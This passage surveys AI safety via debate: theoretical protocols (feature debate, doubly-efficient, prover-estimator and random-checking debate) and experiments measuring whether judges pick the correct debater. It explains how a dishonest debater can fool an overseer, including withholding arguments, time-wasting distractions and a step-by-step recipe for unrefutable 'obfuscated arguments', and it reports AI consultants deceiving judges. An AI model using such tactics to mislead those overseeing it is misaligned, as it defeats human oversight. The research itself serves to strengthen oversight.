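A different kind of move removes all the mistakes. A names three days that he says favour him, and B wins only by showing that one of them does not. A can now win exactly when he is right, and the judge has to check at most one report. Like the seller who states a grade, A makes a large claim without proving it, and the judge relies on B to refute it if it is false.

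Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, show how a judge can use even an arbitrary rule to find out which side has more evidence. For example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 rises, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other. The politician has time to check four examples from each, but both economists can easily find four, so the examples alone don't show which side has more evidence.

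The politician can announce a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples and award the debate to whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets, while the one with 8 can form only 70. The weaker side therefore has a 70 in 36,030 chance of winning, or about 0.2%. If the politician ranked single examples instead, that chance would be 8 in 40, or 20%.

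This is impractical as it stands, because the politician recognises 200 historical periods and would have to rank about 65 million sets. A cruder version would favour examples from countries with seven letters in their names. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that determining whether a given debate has a rule that never fails is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. And the method only measures how many examples each side has. If the 8 examples come from careful studies and the 32 from poor ones, the politician will usually pick the wrong economist.

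### When it pays to hide an argument

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, an aspect that favours a debater can never hurt him. An argument can hurt the debater who makes it, even if it is true and useful in itself, because it can rescue an opponent's argument. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé study this problem in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, using a game in which each party wants the judge to accept one particular argument. Everyone submits arguments at once, and the judge accepts those in the grounded extension.

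Their simplest example is a chain of four arguments, each of which attacks the next. It could be a dispute about a bridge:

1. Xavier saw the engineer at the bridge on Monday.
2. Yasmin says that the engineer's report is worthless because she was on leave on Monday.
3. Zoe says that the timetable is wrong, because the engineer reported on Monday that the bridge had closed.
4. Xavier says that the bridge is open because the timetable lists it as open.

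Xavier wants the judge to accept the fourth argument. If everyone discloses everything, his sighting of the engineer defeats Yasmin's objection, so the engineer's report stands and the judge rejects the timetable. Xavier can win without saying anything false by keeping quiet about the sighting, because Yasmin's objection then defeats the report and the judge concludes that the bridge is open.

Rahwan and colleagues prove that full disclosure is everyone's best strategy, whatever the others do, if nobody holds an argument that attacks their own favoured argument, directly or through a longer chain with an odd number of attacks. Xavier fails this condition because his sighting is three attacks away from his claim about the timetable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If Xavier could also show that the engineer's report was about another bridge, he would win anyway and have nothing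 to gain by hiding the sighting.

An earlier paper, Rahwan and Larson's *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (2008), assumes that each party wants the judge to accept as many of its arguments as possible. A politician might want this, since every rejected argument is embarrassing. The paper proves that full disclosure is then the best strategy exactly when no party has arguments that attack one another, either directly or through a chain of an odd number of attacks.

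Both results assume that someone would catch a party who made up an argument. If parties can also lie, Rahwan and colleagues add the condition that no argument a party lacks would help defend the argument it favours. This condition rules out useful lies, so it is hard to meet in a real dispute.

Xavier succeeds only because nobody else saw the engineer. If Zoe had seen her too, Zoe would have said so to save her own argument. Opposed interests protect the judge only if the evidence that one party wants to hide is also available to a rival who wants to use it. AI safety debate has an advantage here if both debaters are copies of one model with access to the same information.

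### Kovařík and Carey's model

Kovařík and Carey assume that both debaters know everything relevant and ask whether the truth then wins. Their model has a set of possible worlds, each with a probability, and the debaters see which world is actual. They answer a question and argue as in the 2018 proposal, and the judge can check one fact. The debate's error is the distance between the winner's answer and the truth.

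Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth promoting if its error is zero in every possible world and at every equilibrium. They also define a looser version, in which the error never exceeds some small number. Covering every equilibrium matters because, as in the cheap-talk case, a good equilibrium may exist beside a useless one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) similarly requires every equilibrium to give correct answers to almost all questions. Li and colleagues go further with a protocol in which honest and correct play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

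To get exact results, Kovařík and Carey study a simple case called feature debate. A world is a list of features, and each argument reveals one of them. The debaters don't lie, because the opponent could point to the lie and the judge could check it. The judge knows how likely each world is, updates correctly on what the debaters reveal, and considers up to N features from each side. Each debater answers with a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that a claim is true. Debaters lose points for the distance between their own answer and the judge's final belief, and gain points for the opponent's distance.

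If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth promoting. The proof resembles the argument about a naive judge with two options. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, and the opponent cannot prevent it. But if the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be 1, the largest possible.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if its deck, cables and foundations are all sound, and they are. The judge thinks each part is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and so starts with a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 that the bridge is safe. Alice answers 1, meaning that the bridge is safe, and Bob answers 0, meaning that it is not.

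Alice and Bob each reveal one fact. Alice reveals that the deck is sound, which raises the judge's belief to 1/4. Bob reveals the colour of the paint, which doesn't change the belief. Because 1/4 is closer to Bob's answer than to Alice's, Bob wins, even though his answer is false and the fact he revealed is irrelevant.

| Reveals for each side | Judge's final belief that the bridge is safe | Result |
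|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | Bob wins |
| 2 | 1/2 | Tie |
| 3 | 1 | Alice wins |

Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. If any part were faulty, Bob could win by revealing that part alone. With one reveal each, he therefore wins in all eight possible worlds, and he is right in seven of them. A judge who always answered "unsafe" without listening would be right just as often.

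Alice could improve her score by answering dishonestly. If the debaters may choose any number, the only optimal answer in the one-reveal debate is 1/4, since that is what the judge will believe at the end. An honest answer of 1 would lose to it. The optimal answer is therefore off by 3/4, even though both debaters know that the bridge is safe.

The error can be larger if the judge initially finds the truth less likely. If the judge gives each part only a 1% chance of being sound, the judge still gives the bridge only a 1% chance of being safe after the debaters reveal that two parts are sound. In Kovařík and Carey's proof, a feature can take any value from 0 to 1, and the claim is true only if every relevant feature is exactly 1. The judge gives this probability 0 until the last feature is revealed, so if the debate is one round too short, the error is 1.

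### Unstable questions and distractions

Some questions are hard for both debaters. Suppose several switches control one lamp, which is on if an odd number of them are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge's belief that the lamp is on stays at 1/2 until the debaters have revealed every switch, because the last one could still change the answer. Unless one debater has time to reveal them all, the optimal answer is 1/2 and the judge learns nothing from the debate.

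The judge may also swing from one side to the other. Suppose all the switches are up but the judge thinks that switches are nearly always down. When a debater reveals the first switch, the judge becomes almost sure that the lamp is on. After the second, the judge is almost sure that it is off. Each later switch reverses the judge's opinion again, so the judge is always confident that whoever spoke last is right.

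A dishonest debater can also use up the time with distractions. Suppose a bolt was once missing from the bridge, but a crew replaced it. Both events are so unlikely that a judge who has heard of neither ignores them. When Bob reveals that the bolt was missing, the judge's belief that the bridge is safe drops to almost nothing. Alice has to use her next turn to reveal the repair, which only restores the judge's original belief. If there are several such bolts, Bob can do this repeatedly. And if Alice needs five facts to show that one repair was adequate, she uses five turns for each of his.

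Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting some of these failures by checking whether it matters who speaks last. Suppose optimal debaters would leave the judge 20% sure that the bridge is safe if Bob spoke last, and 90% sure if Alice did. Every answer between 20% and 90% is then optimal, so wherever the truth lies, at least one optimal answer misses it by 35 points or more. A large last-speaker advantage is therefore a sign that a debate is far from truth promoting.

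A small advantage from speaking last does not show that the debate is working. In the one-reveal debate about the bridge, the judge's belief ends at 1/4 whoever speaks last, and Bob's false answer wins both times. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the honest player did only three percentage points better when speaking second. This suggests that instability was not a serious problem, but such a small difference would not reveal an unfair question.

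### Independent evidence

Debates work better when each argument is a separate piece of evidence, as the pros and cons of buying a car often roughly are. Each piece then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, regardless of what else the judge has heard, and both debaters do best to reveal their strongest evidence first. The order in which the debaters speak doesn't matter, and there is only one optimal answer.

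Suppose the judge starts with even odds that a car is reliable. Three pieces of evidence for reliability multiply the odds by 8, 4 and 2, and two pieces against it divide them by 4 and 2. After one argument from each side, the odds are 8/4, or 2 to 1 in the car's favour. After two each they are 4 to 1, and after all the evidence they are 8 to 1. The judge favours the right side from the first round, whereas the judge in the bridge debate could not do so until hearing the last relevant fact.

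Even when the pieces of evidence are independent, the judge can favour the wrong side for several rounds. Suppose the only evidence for the car is one strong piece that multiplies the odds by 8, while ten weak pieces each divide them by 1.5. After one round the odds are about 5 to 1 that the car is reliable, but the full evidence makes them about 7 to 1 that it is not. The judge favours the wrong side until the sixth round. Kovařík and Carey show that the error depends on the difference between what the two sides have left to reveal, and here, after the first round, one side has nothing left while the other has nine weak pieces.

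The judge can at least tell when it is too early to stop. Since each side reveals its strongest evidence first, nothing it reveals later can be stronger than its latest piece. After the first round, nine more pieces that each divide the odds by 1.5 would together divide them by about 38. That is more than enough to overturn odds of 5 to 1, so a judge who knows that nine rounds remain should keep listening. If the remaining evidence could not reverse the result, the judge could end the debate.

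Kovařík and Carey prove a similar result for questions on which some features matter much more than others. Suppose each feature can affect the answer by at most half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. If the answer can vary by at most 1 in total, the error is at most 1/8 after 9 rounds and 1/16 after 16, so the debaters can get close to the truth long before they have revealed everything.

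### Claims instead of facts

The debaters in this model can only reveal features, one at a time. Kovařík and Carey think real debates may depend on broad claims that commit a debater, as Alice's total did in the prime-counting debate. If Alice could claim that the deck, cables and foundations are all sound, and the judge accepted this unless Bob revealed a faulty part, she would win the bridge debate without revealing anything. If the claim were false, Bob could defeat it with one reveal. The lamp debate becomes easy too, since Alice could state the position of every switch and Bob could win only by revealing one she had got wrong.

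With such claims, the length of the honest case matters less, but the judge again depends on Bob to find any flaw. In the model, Bob sees every feature of the world and knows at once which part of the bridge is faulty, whereas a real opponent might have to inspect ten thousand welds.

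## Whether a false argument can cost too much to refute

Suppose Alice claims that a bridge is safe because all ten thousand of its welds are sound. Bob knows she is wrong, because the bridge sagged in a load test, but he doesn't know which weld is faulty. The judge has time to inspect one weld, and whichever one Bob picks will almost certainly be sound. If Bob brings up the load test, Alice can reply that the testers must have made a mistake somewhere, although she can't tell where.

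Alice's case is an obfuscated argument. It contains a flaw, but finding it would take more work than Bob can do. Debate as an AI safety method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and here the lie took one sentence while refuting it could take thousands of inspections.

### How human debaters ran into the problem

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe trials of AI safety debate in which people played both the debaters and the judge, often on physics questions. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them. Some debaters dodged questions, so the new rules made each side state explicit claims and then argue about one of them. Debaters could also win by exaggerating their confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, a judge who rewards the debater whose probability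 was closer to the outcome will prefer the exaggerator 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano switched to a scoring rule under which debaters do best on average by stating the right probability.

They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which debaters can build with a simple method. The debater starts with an answer that may be false and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts this claim, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

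The recipe works because the dishonest debater doesn't need to know which step is false. Suppose F is false, and nobody knows whether A is true. The statements "A" and "if A then F" together imply F. Exactly one of them is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split both statements again in a similar way. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, and only one is false.

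Barnes and Christiano report that they could apparently build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. They saw no way to find the flaw except to go through every step. Their examples from the trials show that people can use this strategy, but Barnes and Christiano give no count of how often it fooled judges.

### Why "I cannot find the flaw" settles nothing

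Bob could tell the judge that Alice's argument has a flaw he cannot find, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. No known method can find those primes in a reasonable time, but a computer can quickly establish that they exist. For example, if an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, which shows that 91 is not prime without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. More reliable tests of this kind work on numbers with hundreds of digits.

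An honest debater argues that RSA-2048 has prime factors because a test detects them, and gives a two-step proof that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none. The honest debater knows that one of these steps is false. If she could always tell which, she could keep narrowing the range until she found a factor, which nobody can do. She can only reply that there must be a flaw somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her two-step proof.

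This particular lie probably wouldn't fool a careful judge. The honest debater might explain that checking her proof is far easier than finding the factors, so a critic who finds no mistake in it probably hasn't missed one. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about ordinary arguments, where an honest debater may have no such explanation.

Honest arguments about their physics questions were also long. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written down. The debaters barely disagreed about any single step, and the largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. But small doubts add up in a long argument. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A dishonest critic can therefore discredit a sound argument by raising a 1% doubt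 about each step, because few judges can reliably tell 99% from 100%.

An expert may have reached the answer more directly, using concepts and intuitions from seeing many similar problems. But she has to give the judge an argument that a layperson can check, and she may not know that argument any better than her opponent does.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the conclusion were false. This is possible if the argument is small enough to search, or if its conclusion would be false only if the argument contained many errors. Later protocols depend on one of these conditions.

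### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, is for arguments that the debaters can write out in full. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Alice writes down every step of her reasoning.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, taking for granted the earlier steps it relies on. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

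An honest Alice does the work once, and an honest Bob does it once too, comparing his steps with hers until he reaches one that differs. The amount of work they do doesn't depend on how cleverly the other side lies, so the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge answers only one question, however many steps the argument has. The protocol assumes Bob can check every step himself, so a flaw can't stay hidden from him.

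Human judges don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version in which Alice states the probability that a judge would say yes at each step, as in the caffeine review. To draw the answer that the rest of the argument will assume, each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The answer is yes if the result is no higher than Alice's probability. Neither debater can rig the draw as long as the other picks at random.

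In this version, small errors can add up over a long argument, so the guarantee requires a limit, K, on how far they can spread. If Alice is never off by more than 0.001 at any step, the probability of the final answer may change by at most K × 0.001. The number of human ratings grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, however, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, so the theorem shows how the number of ratings grows but does not provide a practical procedure.

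The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that it requires the whole argument to exist in a form that people could check, even though they will check only one step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post on this work, explains why that may be impossible. A model may solve a problem quickly with rules of thumb it learned from a vast amount of text, but an argument for its answer that people could follow might be as long as all of that text.

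Suppose an AI system needs 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000, so the full explanation has a million steps. Letting Alice write down only her own 1,000 steps and then expand the one that Bob challenges would cut the total to 2,000, but it would also let her make an obfuscated argument again. She could fill her 1,000 steps with questions that neither debater can answer and get just one of them wrong, and Bob would have to expand them all to find it.

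The post considers letting Bob test whether Alice is bluffing. If she claims to know that a huge number has no factor in some range, he can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the factors, so he can show that she is only pretending to be able to find them. But Bob can't always set such a test, because for some puzzles that use cryptographic hash functions, it is hard to produce even one puzzle together with its solution.

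### Making the opponent estimate instead of search

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, builds the argument, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part of it is to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
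2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A calculation shows what these new probabilities imply about the question. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
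5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat the process with that.
6. In the last round, the judge's answer takes the place of the calculation.

Suppose Alice gives a false answer and supports it with 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one sub-claim is false and that he doesn't know which. This gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true and is consistent with his view that her answer is wrong. Alice then has to pick a sub-claim and say whether 99% is too high or too low. If she says it is too low, she is right 99 times in 100 and gains 0.01 each time, but the other time she loses 0.99. Her average gain is zero, so she can't benefit from a flaw that neither of them can find.

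The paper proves that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who does about this well with not much more computing power than she has. The proof starts with poor probabilities and improves them until Alice can't tell them from the truth. Each improvement uses the correct answers, which nobody has in practice, so the proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training has to find him. The limit on Bob's computing power also assumes that Alice uses only a few sub-claims at a time. Bob has to consider every combination of true and false, and the bound on his work contains a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of sub-claims. With ten sub-claims, this factor is over a billion.

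An honest Alice has a different difficulty when her answer is right and all 100 sub-claims are true. A dishonest Bob can again insist that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever sub-claim she picks, she will be right that 99% is too low, but she gains only 0.01, even though Bob was completely wrong about her answer.

The protocol therefore protects Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that when each sub-claim has at most some small chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ times that. For an argument that needs all 100 of its sub-claims, ρ is 100, since a 1% doubt about each can add up to certainty that one of them is false. The points at stake are multiplied by ρ each round so that Alice gains more when Bob's story fails than she lost earlier. If the designers set ρ at 4, the stakes grow too slowly to make up for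 an error that Bob has spread over 100 sub-claims.

Honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum average score, whatever Bob does, if her argument is stable and she answers every sub-claim correctly. She may lose with an unstable argument even though she is right, because the protocol provides no way to distinguish her case from an obfuscated lie.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are co-authors of the July 2026 revision. They also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same kinds of question.

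### Checking at random

In this simpler protocol, by Li and colleagues, the parties first agree on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as "the claim holds if most of the published papers are sound and support it". They also agree on the number of levels in the debate and on a limit to how sensitive an argument may be to errors. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks it into sub-claims and states whether each is true. If her statements don't yield her answer under the agreed rule, she loses.
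3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her statements. If it exceeds the limit, he objects, and she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend what she said about it in the same way.
5. At the last level, the judge answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches, and otherwise Bob wins.

Suppose a claim is true only if a majority of papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so she has misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from the two-thirds she named, his chance of finding a misreported one is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 1/4.

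If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, she loses the majority if even one of the 50 doesn't. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching her, so the protocol lets him object instead. The table shows what happens in between.

| Papers Alice names, out of 99 | Fewest false ones if the claim is false | Chance that a random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
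| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |

In these cases, sensitivity is 1 divided by the chance of catching a false claim with one check. If the limit is 4, Alice has to name at least 66 papers.

For other rules, Bob may need to check some sub-claims more often than others. He gives each sub-claim a weight, keeping the sum of the weights as small as possible while making sure that every set of errors that could overturn the result has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum is the sensitivity, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity. It equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate.

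For example, suppose a claim holds only if an official register and most of 99 witnesses confirm it, and Alice says that the register and 66 witnesses do. The claim fails if she is lying about the register, so the register gets a weight of 1. It also fails if she is lying about 17 of the witnesses, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17. The weights add up to about 4.9. Bob should therefore check the register about one time in five, and otherwise check one of the 66 witnesses at random. His chance of catching a false claim is then at least one in five, whether Alice lied about the register or the witnesses.

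### Three levels deep

Now suppose that whether a paper counts as support depends in the same way on 99 measurements, and each measurement on 99 entries in a laboratory's records. The full argument then depends on 99³ = 970,299 entries. Alice claims two-thirds support at every level, but her main claim is false.

Bob picks a paper at random and has at least a 1/4 chance of picking one that Alice has misreported. If he does, her argument for that paper also has a false conclusion, so he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a misreported measurement, and then the same chance of picking a misreported entry. Each run of the debate therefore has at least a 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64 chance of catching her.

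A 1 in 64 chance of catching her is small, but the parties can repeat the debate. The chance that she survives 190 runs is (63/64)¹⁹⁰, or about 5%, so 190 runs with one question each for the judge catch a false claim about 95% of the time. Someone who checked everything would have to check 970,299 entries. If Bob had to accept bare majorities of 50 out of 99 at every level, the chance of catching her in each run could fall to 1 in 125,000, and he would need about 374,000 runs.

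An honest Bob can admit that he doesn't know which paper is wrong and still catch Alice, because she may use only arguments whose conclusions are false when many steps are false. A dishonest Bob gains nothing by claiming that a sound argument has a hidden flaw, because he has to pick a step, and every step is right.

This assumes that the judge never makes mistakes. If the judge answered 1% of the final questions wrongly, at random, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 runs. A single loss therefore couldn't prove that she was wrong. The parties would have to compare the number of losses with the number they expect from the judge's mistakes, which would take more runs.

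The agreed rule also has to be a good one. The debate can establish that most of the papers are sound and support a claim, but people have to decide beforehand whether the claim follows from that.

### A stronger guarantee

The guarantee of prover-estimator debate concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. For every dishonest strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that can hold down her score, but he may need a different reply each time. This is limited reassurance, because there may be no single reply that works against all her dishonest strategies, just as no single move in rock-paper-scissors beats all the others.

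In Li and colleagues' protocol, following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. Bob makes the same calculation and the same kind of random choice against every Alice, which should make training easier. Under prover-estimator debate, Bob must keep adapting to Alice, so its designers recommend giving Bob several training updates for each one Alice receives.

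The two protocols also give different guarantees about a single question. In prover-estimator debate, Alice's score depends on her accuracy over a range of questions, so training can push her towards honesty even though some individual results are misleading. Li and colleagues prove that enough runs of their protocol will very probably expose a false answer to any particular question, which is the guarantee someone needs to find out whether a specific bridge is safe.

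### Why a cleverer protocol would not help much

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better with the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 steps, and a checker has time to ask the judge about only ten of them. However the checker chooses them, at least one step has no more than a 10% chance of being checked. If that step is the false one, the checker will miss it at least 90% of the time.

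The general result holds even if the checker sees the whole structure of the argument, has an honest Bob to help, and can choose each question based on earlier answers. To be right 95% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the checker still needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions, where ρ is the sensitivity and d is the number of levels. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that is 0.9 × 64, or at least 58 questions. The protocol uses about 190, so a better one could reduce that number by at most about 70%.

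The proof assumes that people can learn what the judge thinks only by asking. If they could examine how the judge reaches an answer, they might need fewer questions, as computer scientists have found with ordinary programs. Li and colleagues doubt that this would work for human judgement, because someone would need to be able to read the "code" behind it.

Removing the opponent doesn't avoid the problem either. Chen and colleagues replace the two debaters with a single AI system that has to prove its answer to the judge. They cite a proof by other researchers that if a result depends on every one of the judge's answers, the judge may have to check them all. One of their own solutions is for calculations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of those answers are wrong.

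They suggest making more tasks robust in this way by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless judges but not against a liar. If an argument has 100 necessary steps and five people judge each one, a liar can change the result by misreporting only three of the 500 answers, all on the same step.

### True claims that lose

An honest Alice can lose under these protocols when her argument is too sensitive. If Bob wins by objecting, the judge learns that her argument was too sensitive, which is little evidence that her claim is false. For example, 50 papers out of 99 is a majority, but she cannot defend that claim this way if the limit is 4.

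This problem mainly affects arguments with long chains of necessary steps. If a bridge is safe as long as its deck, cables and foundations are all sound, the sensitivity is 3, and Bob has a one-in-three chance of picking the faulty part. If it is safe only when all 10,000 welds are sound, the sensitivity is 10,000. If engineers had instead designed the bridge to stand unless at least 500 welds failed, a false claim that it was safe would require at least 500 bad welds, and the sensitivity would fall to 20. That reduction depends on how the bridge was built, so Alice can't achieve it by arguing more skilfully.

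Contracts can be as fragile as the ten thousand welds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use legal drafting as their example and note that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. The claim that none of a contract's 500 clauses harms the client has a sensitivity of 500. Doubly-efficient debate can handle this claim if Bob can assess every clause, but the protocols that rely on stable arguments cannot, unless Alice finds another way to support it.

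One wrong step can also ruin a mathematical proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring debaters to write their mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and using debate for the rest. This would work best if most other important claims rested on many pieces of evidence, as claims in the empirical sciences often do. Nobody yet knows how many of the questions people would want to ask an AI system have arguments of that kind.

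## Whether judges side with the correct debater in experiments

A debate protocol can narrow a dispute to a single question, but someone still has to judge that question, and the theorems mostly assume that the judge gets it right. To test real judges, researchers stage debates about questions with known answers and count how often the judge picks the right side. They compare this accuracy with that of guessing, the judge's opinion before the debate, a judge who answers alone, or consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer unopposed.

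### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Many of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues had people argue for rival answers in a single turn, and found that this did not help human judges answer the questions (*Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, 2022). They then tried two turns, which didn't help either.

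Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, in an experiment that Julian Michael describes in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge could not see, and they could show the judge quotes certified as genuine. A judge who guessed between the two answers would be right half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, and 74% of the time after hearing a single human consultant. The consultants could quote the story too, so the ten-point difference is a better measure of what an opponent adds than the 34-point gain over guessing.

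Consultants had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, and those who defended it deceived the judge 40% of the time. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to supply the evidence that such a consultant leaves out.

Judges were right 78% of the time in debates between AI systems, no better than the 80% in AI consultancy. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for humans. The AI consultants were also poor at arguing for wrong answers, which made consultancy look better.

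In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used a stronger debater, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and selected the best of 16 drafts of its arguments. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 161 of 953 judgments (17%) across debates and consultancies. In 67% of the errors in debates, the correct debater had chosen poor quotes, often passing over one that would have settled the question. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence.

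In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. To find out why, the researchers read 24 debates that their best judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly.

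Twelve of the 24 were about logic puzzles, and the judge had reasoned badly in 11 of those. Often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument, as Irving and colleagues expected honest debaters to do. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. Half of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing the reading that suited its answer.

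In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) again used stories that the judge could not read. They trained a model by having it debate copies of itself, and judges became more accurate. An earlier attempt to train debaters on the same stories had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

The clearest successes in these years came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Part of the benefit was therefore that the debaters found the relevant passage for the judge. But a person supervising an AI system can often see all of its work and still not know whether it is right.

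### When the judge can see the whole problem

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this harder case on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One AI system, the proposer, solves the problem. A second, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend a view it thinks is false. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

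Elasky and colleagues scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, because a judge that approves everything can still have high accuracy.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve alone | Change in score from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | +15.7 points |
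| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The judge's own skill at the task does not explain the pattern, since Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles and still gained 14 points.

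In the critic-judge pairs where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge had been before hearing any debate, and that the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict after consultancy, it had done some of its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases. With a critic present, this fell to between 16% and 31%.

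It's hard to say which difference matters more, because there are only five pairs and the two differences always appear together. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues add a mathematics task and say more simply that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

Debate helped mostly by leading judges to reject wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, it lowered the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not help judges as much as debate did, so the improvement came from the criticism and not just from more text.

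In the successful pairs, later rounds made almost no difference to the verdict. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic could often name an input on which the program failed, and the judge could check this without the debaters first narrowing the question.

### Judges who start with an opinion

A judge may also have made up their mind before the debate starts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, reports a test using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. For the COVID-19 part, they chose 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, and they recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. Either two AI advisers argued opposite sides or one argued alone.

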